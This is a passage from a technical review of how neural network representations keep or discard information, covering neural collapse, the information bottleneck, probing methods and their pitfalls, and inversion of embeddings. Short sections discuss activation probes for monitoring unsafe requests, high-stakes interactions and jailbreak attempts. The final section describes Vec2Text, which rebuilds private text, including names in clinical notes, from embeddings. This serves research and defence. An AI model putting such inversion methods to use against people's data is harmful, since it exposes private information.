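where u_i is the weight of μ_i in the task. Species has a compatibility of 0.9 here, and colour 0.4. The question "Is this a black cat?" depends equally on all three functions and scores 0.61. On tasks that score at least 0.8, a linear probe on the species encoder leaves at most 26% of the variance unexplained. No other one-dimensional encoder has as good a worst case.

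### How far the theory reaches

The paper's proofs cover classification, regression, learning from altered copies, rebuilding an input from a corrupted version, and embedding the nodes of a graph. Zhai's doctoral thesis, also titled *Contextures*, adds caption matching, imitation of a larger model's representations, and versions of generative modelling and preference training rewritten to fit the theory. For some methods, the loss changes the ranking of the functions; ordinary classification, for example, gives more weight to larger classes.

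These proofs cover squared-error objectives and closely related ones. Most classifiers and language models are trained on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer, and Zhai leaves that case as an open problem. The theory also makes three assumptions, all of which may fail for real networks: the data distribution stays the same between training and later use, the network is flexible enough to represent the singular functions, and training finds the minimum.

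If large networks are flexible enough, they should come close to the predicted space. Zhai and colleagues tested this on a dataset that describes 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish, by eight features each. Each animal's context was one of its 30 nearest neighbours in the data, chosen at random. They computed the top 128 singular functions directly and compared them with the representations of networks trained on the same context.

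At the best network sizes, the similarity reached 0.9 on a measure that ignores invertible linear changes, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap between each animal's ten nearest neighbours in the two spaces exceeded 0.8. Similarity rose with width and depth at first, then stopped rising or fell. With three hidden layers, it peaked at 512 units per layer. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so Zhai and colleagues suspect that the larger networks were harder to train in the same number of passes through the data. They conclude that enlarging the network eventually brings little benefit and that further progress needs better contexts, and they propose a score for contexts.

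The test was favourable because the networks trained on an objective whose minimum the theory already gives, so it mainly checked whether training could find that minimum. Even so, the networks tended to use too few dimensions, and Zhai had to give them 512 outputs and extract the best 128 directions. The direct calculation is too slow for huge datasets, so we can't tell from this result how close a model like CLIP comes to its predicted space.

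### Neural collapse

When each image in a classification task has a single label with no uncertainty, every distinction within a class has a singular value of 0. According to the theory, keeping these distinctions has no benefit for the network, and long training can remove them almost entirely.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) trained 480 image classifiers, using three architectures and seven datasets, and continued long after they classified practically all the training images correctly. The output representations of training images from the same class converged on their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of these angles is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about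 96° for ten. The readout's weight vectors lined up with the class means, and the network came to assign each image to the class whose mean was nearest its representation.

If this process ran to completion, the representation of a training image would be one of C points, one for each class, and would carry at most log₂ C bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. Pose, background and colour could not be recovered from it except where they correlate with the class. Similarities between classes would also disappear, since the mean for cats would be as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks.

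The contexture theory explains which space the representation spans when there are as many coordinates as classes. It doesn't explain why the lengths and angles become equal, or why variation also disappears from any spare coordinates, which have no effect on the minimum.

It is less clear whether collapse is common in practice. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of it on two image and two text datasets within the standard number of training steps. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* likewise concludes that inspecting feature layers in deep networks and a visual area of the brain does not support collapse. A small difference between two vectors can also carry as much information as a large one. If the vectors for two cats differ by a millionth along some direction, a linear probe can multiply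 that difference by a million, provided the numbers are precise enough.

Incomplete collapse is one reason a classifier's representation remains useful for other tasks. Another is that some tasks need only the classes. To separate animals from vehicles, for instance, a linear probe can add up the evidence for each animal class.

New classes can benefit too, because their images need not map to the old class means. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes a theoretical result by Galanti and co-workers that if a network collapses on many source classes, with many images of each, its error on new classes should be small even with few labelled examples. They reason that new classes of a similar kind will also form tight clusters.

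Few-shot transfer does not require full collapse. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that encoders trained without labels need low variation only along the directions that separate the new classes. Collapse does not help with questions about differences within an old class, such as which way a cat is facing, because the answer must come from the variation that remains.

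### The information bottleneck dispute

Two decades before the work on neural collapse, Naftali Tishby and co-workers had proposed a general principle for what a representation should discard. Their information bottleneck, from 2000, seeks a representation R of the input X that minimises

I(X; R) − β I(Y; R)

where Y is the correct answer and β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. For the four pictures with species labels, and β above 1, the best R keeps the one bit about species and drops the one bit about colour.

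In 2015 and 2017, Tishby and co-workers argued that ordinary training does this on its own. In their account, the network first gains information about the answer (the fitting phase) and then loses information about the input (the compression phase). They held that the compression phase makes networks perform well on new inputs.

Andrew Saxe and co-workers challenged this account in 2018, starting with how the information was measured. A trained network always produces the same vector for the same image. If it gives each of 1,024 equally likely images its own vector, I(X; R) is 10 bits, however close together the vectors are. For continuous inputs, I(X; R) can be infinite. Earlier researchers had obtained finite, changing values by rounding the activations into bins.

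Those networks used the tanh function, which levels off near −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more activations fall into the same bins near these extremes, so the measured information drops. Saxe and colleagues found that networks whose units replace negative sums with zero generally did not compress information in this way, but could still perform well on new inputs. They concluded that compression depends on the nonlinear function and is not what makes networks generalise.

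One reply is to add a little random noise to the representation before measuring it. Nearby vectors then become hard to tell apart, and the information falls when they cluster, whatever the nonlinear function. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, used this approach to link compression to neural collapse. They prove that

I(X; R) − I(Y; R) ≤ V / (2σ²)

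The left side is the surplus information, which is about the input but not the answer. V is the average squared distance of the vectors from their class mean, and σ is the size of the noise, both on a scale where the longest vector has length 1. As the vectors in each class move closer to their mean, V shrinks and so does the limit on surplus information.

But the limit depends heavily on the noise. With V = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the surplus is at most 0.5 in natural units, or about 0.7 bits. With σ = 0.01, the same vectors could hold up to about 72 bits of surplus. How much information a network has discarded therefore depends on how precisely its vectors can be read.

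Sakamoto and Sato also explain why compression can come late. Under certain assumptions about the network and its training, the time needed to fit the training data does not depend on the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but the time needed for the classes to contract is inversely proportional to it. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, surplus information fell after the networks had fitted the training data, and it fell sooner with stronger weight decay. Accuracy on new digits also improved late, as the classes contracted. The information estimates were rough, and some were negative, which the true values cannot be, but a second measure of statistical dependence showed the same trend.

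Many networks may never reach the compression stage. *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* reports that common rules for stopping training tend to end it before compression starts or just as it starts. Compression was also more prominent when measured on the training data than on other data, which could mean it is linked to overfitting.

The replies support a version of compression in which vectors of the same class move closer together. They do not show that every network must go through this phase or needs it to perform well. A separate 2019 study by Goldfeld and co-workers also found that networks can generalise without it.

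### Language-model training as lossy compression

Lossy compression saves space by discarding detail, as JPEG does with subtle variations in colour. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning is Forgetting* that language models learn this way. In their version of the bottleneck, the input is the text before a given point and the answer is the text after it.

The researchers studied saved checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open language models, on 10,000 samples of web text. To estimate information, they compared the direction of each vector with a set of random reference directions and measured how widely the vectors spread over them. They then measured how much the spread shrank among vectors that shared a particular token or a sequence of up to four tokens, since longer sequences are too rare for this method.

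The model with 7 billion parameters went through both phases. Information about the following text rose first. Then, as improvement in next-token prediction levelled off, information about the preceding text fell. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model fluctuated after the first phase and drifted away from efficient compression. Conklin and colleagues also point to a 2025 study by Ge and co-workers, in which features emerged during training in a pattern consistent with expansion followed by compression.

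For each of 47 open models, Conklin and colleagues divided the information its representations held about the following text by the information they held about the preceding text. This ratio correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (0.52), while information about the following text alone had almost no correlation (0.08). The kind of information a model keeps also seems to matter. The best predictor of performance was how much information the representations held about which of two answers people preferred, with a correlation of 0.76. Further training after the main phase could increase this preference information while barely changing the amount of information about the input.

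These correlations don't show that compression causes good performance, since better training could improve both. The claim that models approach "optimal" compression is also weaker than it sounds, because Conklin and colleagues use the line I(X; R) = I(Y; R) as the limit. This line follows from the data-processing inequality and, as they acknowledge, is generally looser than the true bottleneck limit, so a model's distance from it doesn't measure how far the model is from the best achievable compression. Their estimates also average over all layers, and the final hidden state may keep much more or much less of the input than the average layer.

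## What does a classifier trained on a representation show?

Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to test whether a representation contains information about a particular property, such as a word's part of speech or a text's genre. Several of the studies above did this, because an estimate of how much information a representation holds doesn't identify what that information is about. A probe can score well for several reasons, and much of the literature on probes is about how to distinguish them.

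### A probing study, step by step

Alain and Bengio (2016) named these classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of a frozen image network and trained it to predict the image's class. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they measure the network without changing it.

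Alain and Bengio tested ResNet-50, among other networks, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. On photographs held back from training, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of 16 blocks of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. By the data-processing inequality, information about the class cannot have increased along the way, but a linear classifier could extract more of it from the later layers. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same picture as a page of hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph.

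Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, followed the usual steps in a study of text genre. They froze the language model Mistral-7B and collected labelled examples. Mistral wrote texts in response to 669 prompts, GPT-4 cut them into passages and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people removed the passages with wrong labels. The researchers then ran each passage through Mistral and averaged the vectors at each layer over the passage's tokens. They used 80% of the passages for training probes and the other 20% for testing them. (In such a split, passages from one text belong on the same side, or a probe can score well by recognising the text.)

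The next step is to fit the probe. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(W r + b)

where r is the representation, and training adjusts only W and b. A small nonlinear probe puts one or two layers of units between r and the softmax. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues tried a range of standard classifiers.

The last step is to compare the score with a baseline, which here was the same procedure run on a copy of Mistral with random weights. Such baselines can be strong. In Alain and Bengio's network for handwritten digits, the untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

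The best genre probe reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. On a collection of web texts in eight categories, the best score was 0.71. Scores rose with depth and beat the baseline on both datasets. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues take this to mean that the probes relied on true representations of genre and not on spurious correlations. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the feature that training made easier to read could be one that merely accompanies genre, such as the brackets and semicolons in code.

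### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Suppose a representation encodes only the identity of each word. A probe with enough capacity and examples can still memorise that "dog" is a noun and "quickly" an adverb. It would then predict parts of speech well, although the knowledge of grammar would be in the probe.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented a task that only the probe can learn. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, every "dog" might be tagged as a preposition. The network was not trained on these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

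They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that take a word's context into account. The results for the first of these layers, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the three probes perform almost equally well. But the large nonlinear probe also learned most of the random tags, so its extra 0.1 points may well come from memorising. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which switches off random units during training. It hardly reduced memorising, but making the hidden layer much smaller did. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so choosing a linear probe does not prevent memorising.

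Accuracy and selectivity also ranked the layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first of the two layers than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network, it reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network and on the first layer benefit from easy access to the word's identity, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. The small gap in accuracy between the second layer and the untrained network therefore need not mean that the second layer holds almost no extra information about parts of speech.

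Restricting the probe can also make it miss information. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and a nonlinear one scored 92.3%. The nonlinear probe was not selective at all, since it scored 93.0% on the control task, but some of its advantage over the simplest probe may reflect information that the representation holds in a nonlinear form.

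### The mutual-information objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property from a representation and learning the task. In their view, a probe estimates the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. For any probe,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − L

where L is the probe's average loss in bits, the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct answer. A lower loss brings the estimate closer to the truth, so one should use the best probe available, however large.

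They also object to control tasks. A lookup table that stores each word's tag solves the control task for every word in the training data, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising. The random tags also remove ambiguity, since a word like "love" gets the same tag as a noun and as a verb. One can add that a high control score shows only that a probe can memorise, not whether it did so on the real task.

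But if probes estimate mutual information, there is little reason to use them. A network computes its representation from the sentence S without any randomness, so by the data-processing inequality the representation cannot hold more about T than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assume in addition that different sentences never get exactly the same vectors. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, which gives

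I(T; R) = I(T; S)

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, holds exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does. So does an untrained network that gives each sentence a different representation. A perfect probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about its grammar, which depends on the language and not on the network.

The additional assumption can fail. The toy network's second layer gives both cats the same vector, and real networks round their numbers. In such cases mutual information would show what a network has discarded, but not that it has made anything clearer.

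Pimentel and colleagues also compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, in 11 languages. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and a probe on fastText to 0.39, so context accounted for 0.16 bits. In six of the languages, BERT did no better than fastText, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. This could not happen with perfect probes, because a word's BERT vector also identifies the word. The probes had too little data to extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop asking how much information a representation contains and define how easy it is to extract.

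### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one such definition. They choose a family V of predictors in advance. Each predictor f turns a representation r into a probability f[r](y) for every label y. The uncertainty that remains is the loss of the best predictor in the family:

H_V(Y | R) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](y)

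The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing R:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here H_V(Y) is the loss of the best predictor in V that does not see R. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

Take a label with two equally likely values, which is worth 1 bit. If the best probe in the family has a loss of 0.3 bits, the usable information is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits. A probe would have this loss if it gave the correct label a probability of 0.81 every time, since −log₂ 0.81 is about 0.3. (Software often reports losses in natural logarithms, in which the same loss is 0.21.)

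If one label makes up 90% of the examples, the uncertainty is only 0.47 bits to begin with, so a probe with the same loss extracts only 0.17 bits.

Accuracy can also overstate how much information a probe has extracted. Suppose a probe on the balanced label is right and practically certain 95% of the time, but gives the correct label a probability of one in a million in the remaining cases. Each of those errors has a loss of about 20 bits, so the average loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 bit, which means that by this measure the probe has extracted no information about the label. Other probes in the family may do better, so the result from one trained probe is an estimate from below of what the family can extract.

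The choice of family matters most when a label depends on a combination of coordinates. In the toy network's early layer, the animal is a dog if the activations a and b differ and a cat if they are equal, so the species is their exclusive-or. As we saw earlier, a linear probe whose high scores mean "dog" gives the two cats the same average score as the two dogs. Because the loss is convex in the score, replacing the scores in each pair with their average cannot increase the total loss, and it gives all four pictures the same score. The best common score is 0, which stands for even odds and gives a loss of 1 bit per picture, so the linear probe extracts 0 bits.

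A small nonlinear probe with two hidden units, u = max(0, a − b) and v = max(0, b − a), can compute the score 20(u + v) − 10. The score is 10 for dogs and −10 for cats, which gives a loss of 0.00007 bits, so the probe extracts almost the full 1 bit.

Both results are correct. The classifier's hidden units make the species linearly readable, as the toy network's next layer also did. Xu and colleagues give decryption as another example of processing that creates usable information.

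For linear predictors that assume normally distributed errors with a fixed spread, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the quantity they predict, so the R² values for belief states above also measure usable information. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is very difficult to estimate for long vectors. Richer families of predictors need more data, but for simple families, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

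The researcher chooses the family under this definition, and the linear family is still easier to justify for an output representation than for a hidden layer.

### The cost of learning the probe

Usable information doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020) account for this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, but Bob also needs the probe to decode it.

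In one version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels Bob has, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. Say there are 1,000 balanced binary labels. The first 100 take 100 bits. If a probe trained on those has an average loss of 0.4 bits per label on the next 300, and a probe trained on 400 has an average loss of 0.3 on the last 600, the total is 100 + 120 + 180 = 400 bits. With another representation, the losses might be 0.9 and 0.6, for a total of 730 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 labels could be equally accurate on both representations, but the pattern is harder to learn from the second.

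Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and the control task, using a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags. They also used a second type of code, in which Alice sends the probe itself. With that code, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random tags 470, or about 0.09 and 0.5 bits per label, compared with 5.5 bits per label without a probe. The random tags took more than five times as many bits even though the accuracies were close, and this difference was visible without shrinking the probe by hand.

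The real tags took 103 kilobits on the last layer, so description length ranks the first layer above the last, the opposite of the ranking by selectivity. The two metrics measure different things. The tags are easier to learn from the first layer, perhaps because the word is easier to identify there.

*Conditional probing* removes the word's identity from the comparison. In that paper, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply to Pimentel and colleagues that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. Giving every possible sentence its own number would preserve all the information in the sentence, but a simple predictor could not use the numbers.

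Their method starts from a baseline B, such as a vector for the word without its context. It measures what the representation adds to the baseline:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

One probe takes only the baseline as input, and another takes the baseline and the representation together. Suppose a balanced label carries 1 bit, and a probe can extract 0.8 bits of it from the baseline, 0.5 from the representation and 0.95 from both. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's gives −0.3. The conditional measure instead subtracts the baseline's score from the combined score, which gives 0.15, the information the representation adds beyond the word itself.

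For parts of speech in ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the last, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer was still ahead, but half of its lead under subtraction had come from information about the word's identity. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer successor of BERT, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that most of the information that faded was already available from the word, while information from context lasted into much later layers. The two methods gave the same trend for sentiment and for names of people and places.

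*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) revised the mutual-information approach to allow for limited data and imperfect probes. Under that revision, too, processing can make more information available, so the original objection no longer applies.

### Correlated properties

A probe can be accurate because the representation holds something that happens to go with the label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a plain case in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probes read the vector at the last token. A single feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

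Vocabulary is the most common confound in text. To check for it, researchers train a classifier on word counts alone. For example, probes could predict the strength of the evidence for a medical claim from language models' hidden states, but *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that word counts predicted it better. Adding the hidden states to the word counts did not improve the prediction in any of 22 models. The signal came from the words people use to state well-supported claims.

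In other studies, probes outperform word counts, but by less than they outperform chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe on layer 11 identified which of ten emotions a text described 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, 10.6% for probes trained on shuffled labels, and 54.6% for word counts. The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the procedure does not produce good scores when there is nothing to learn, but only the comparison with word counts shows that little of the score requires a language model. The gap between the probe and word counts was wider in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), where they scored 90% and 73% at identifying the six levels of difficulty in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to classify questions.

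A stricter test uses examples whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 misleading queries to test whether probes on Llama 3.1 8B could identify which capabilities a query requires. On the aspect where the wording was misleading, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers given only the text.

A baseline matters more for some properties than others. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone detect toxic language and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98, but they do worse on sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" is positive. A high score for a toxicity probe is therefore weak evidence that the network represents toxicity rather than just word patterns.

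Constructing the data carefully can also help. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a way to generate examples of a concept without patterns that give away the label, although the researchers checked only a sample of the examples by eye.

### Small samples

A vector in a large language model can have 8,192 coordinates, so with 100 examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had this problem when predicting how a model would respond to 100 prompts about conflicting values. It therefore scored the probe only on examples that had not been used to train it or choose its settings. It also shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times for each layer. A real result should beat nearly all of the shuffled ones.

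Even an unbiased test score is imprecise if the test set is small. An accuracy of 80% on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 72% or 88%. A study that tries many layers and reports the best one will tend to pick a layer that scored well partly by chance.

Dividing the same examples into training and test sets several times does not solve this. Many studies do so and treat the results as independent. With five splits, this shrinks the error bars by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, without any new data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested this procedure on pure noise. A test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 22% to 37% of the time.

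### Do probes work on new data?

If a network represents a property in general terms, a classifier trained on its representations should still detect that property in texts from a new source. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested this with language learners' essays from nine collections in seven languages. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on every fifth layer of seven embedding models to predict the writer's proficiency on the standard European scale.

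The probes' average agreement score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections and 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection the probes had not seen. The probes beat a baseline that used only essay length and average sentence and word length by 0.141 in the first test, but by just 0.043 in the second. So most of what the probes had learned beyond these crude features was information specific to the collections, such as their topics and languages.

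The labels may explain part of the failure. In one collection, three raters graded each essay, while in another the grade was the level of the writer's course. Even a perfect representation of proficiency would not make those labels agree. Performance fell for every type of probe and at every depth, not only for linear probes or at output layers.

Other properties transferred better. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained a probe to read the direction of cause and effect from answers to one set of causal puzzles. It reports accuracies of 84% and 91% at layer 24 on two types of question from another set, where guessing would give 50%. Up to layer 16, transfer was close to chance. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a nonlinear probe to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. On a second set of problems, the probe did almost as well as one trained on that set. But both studies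 tested transfer between datasets of the same kind, which are much more alike than Czech exam papers and Arabic essays.

Probes can also keep working after a network is trained further. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four language models to recognise unsafe requests and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models. Further training had rotated the direction that separates unsafe from safe requests by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.053 and sometimes improved. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so a rotation of 35° keeps most of the original direction.

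Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on a test set designed to have alarming words in its safe requests. On other test sets, how much the probes detected beyond the wording varied.

For practical monitoring, the most relevant comparison may be between a probe and a prompted language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.916 over six datasets for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, slightly below the 0.929 of a prompted model. The probe needs far less compute because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that long inputs and conversations with many turns remain difficult for probes. A later section covers whether probes for deception generalise.

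### Do sparse features make better probes?

Sparse autoencoders cannot add information to a vector, but their features might make a property easier to learn from few or noisy examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including spotting front-page headlines and judging grammar. They used the last token's vector from layer 20, a hidden layer of Gemma-2-9B.

For each task, they picked the sparse features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to those. They compared these sparse probes with five standard methods applied to the original vector, including plain logistic regression. To imitate a researcher who has all of these tools, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. Adding sparse probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. Sparse probes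 also brought no average benefit when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Compared directly with logistic regression, they did no better when the training data contained wrong labels and often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

An interpretable feature can be narrower than the description people give it. For example, a feature for mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was only 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase.

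Earlier results favouring sparse probes came partly from weak baselines. Sparse probes won on 19.6% of 60 tasks when they could combine information from all the tokens of a text and plain probes saw only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the plain probes combine tokens too, this fell to 8.7%. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that studies with positive and negative results differ in several other ways, such as how they select features, so they need not contradict each other.

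A sparse feature did outperform a plain probe in one notable comparison, on a grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that many of the dataset's labels were wrong, and a vote among three language models gave a different label for a quarter of the sentences. On those sentences, the single sparse feature matched the corrected labels better than the probe did.

Probes on sparse autoencoder features may do poorly because of how the autoencoders learn those features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used artificial data with known underlying variables and tested probes on new combinations of them. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did as well as or worse than plain linear probes, but probes on sparse features computed from the true directions did best.

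### What a probing claim should report

A probe's accuracy means something only in comparison with a stated control. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes this as the consensus in Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A sound claim should report:

- the layer and token position of the vectors, with a separate result for the output representation if the claim is about the output;
- the type of probe, the number of training examples and the balance of the labels, so that readers can convert the loss into usable bits;
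- the scores of the same procedure on shuffled or control labels, on an untrained network and on the input alone, and what the representation adds to the input;
- the result on data from a different source;
- the uncertainty, counting repeated splits of the same examples as one sample.

If a probe fails, that shows only that this type of probe could not extract the property, since another type might. To show that the network uses the property, researchers need to change the representation and observe the output.

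## How much of the input can be rebuilt from the output representation?

A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance. Inversion rebuilds the input from its representation, so it can also reveal information that nobody thought to test for. Researchers invert a representation either by searching for an input with a matching representation or by training a decoder.

In a search, the researcher has a vector h, which an encoder φ computed from an unknown input, and looks for an input x that minimises

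‖φ(x) − h‖² + λ R(x)

The first term is the squared distance between h and the vector of x. R(x) is a penalty on implausible inputs, such as images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search can end at an image that looks like noise to a person but has a vector almost identical to h.

A decoder is a network that takes h and produces an image or text. It trains on many pairs of inputs and their vectors, so it also learns what inputs usually look like. Both methods therefore mix information from h with prior knowledge. A decoder trained on photographs tends to make grass green whether or not h contains the grass's colour.

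In the toy network's second layer, the black cat and the white cat share the vector (0, 0). A search for an input that produces this vector could end at either cat. A decoder trained to minimise squared error would produce a grey cat, the average of the two. A decoder that samples from the possible inputs would produce each cat half the time, so its samples would show that the vector doesn't specify the cat's colour.

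### Images

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) inverted image classifiers by searching for images that produce a given representation. Several layers kept photographically accurate information about the image, but they differed in how sensitive they were to changes in geometry and lighting.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders that recovered an image's colours and rough contours from the higher layers of a network trained on ImageNet, and even from its predicted class probabilities. The readout produces these probabilities, so the colour information can't lie only in the directions of the penultimate layer that the readout ignores. Presumably the small probabilities of the wrong classes carry it. For example, the network might give "fire engine" a slightly higher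 probability for a red sports car than for a blue one. Complete neural collapse would remove such differences between training images of the same class.

A blurred reconstruction is hard to interpret, because the detail may be missing from the vector or the decoder may have averaged over it. Later decoders avoid the averaging. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and supplied the representation at each step. The representation was a vector of 2,048 numbers from an encoder trained without labels. Different starting noise gives different images for the same vector. The vector doesn't determine the features that vary between these images. It probably does contain the features they share, though some of those may come from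 what the decoder learned about photographs in general. The samples were very close to the original image, so this encoder had kept far more than the kind of object shown.

### Text

Early attempts on text recovered words but not their order. According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of a sentence's words in 2020. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, went on to recover whole passages with a method called Vec2Text, which combines a decoder with a search:

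1. A decoder guesses a text from the embedding.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the original encoder to get its embedding.
3. A second network receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. The correction becomes the new guess, and the process repeats for up to 50 rounds. The best version keeps several candidates in each round, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

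An early guess at a Wikipedia sentence about a German glass artist had the right name, month and country but the wrong day, year and town. By the fourth round, the guess matched the original sentence exactly.

| Encoder and text | Length in tokens | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, web passages | 32 | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, web passages | 81 | 8.0% |

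Exact recovery falls quickly as the input gets longer, partly because a single wrong token counts as a failure. At 81 tokens, the reconstructions still had most of the right words, with an F1 score of 0.84.

Most of the detail came from matching the embedding. With a simpler search that kept one candidate at a time, Vec2Text recovered 52% of the 32-token texts after 50 rounds, but only 4.2% when Morris and colleagues did not embed each guess. Starting from random tokens instead of the decoder's guess made almost no difference. In a test on 32-token extracts from clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names. Other researchers had inserted these fake names into the anonymised notes, so the decoder could hardly have inferred them from the medical details.

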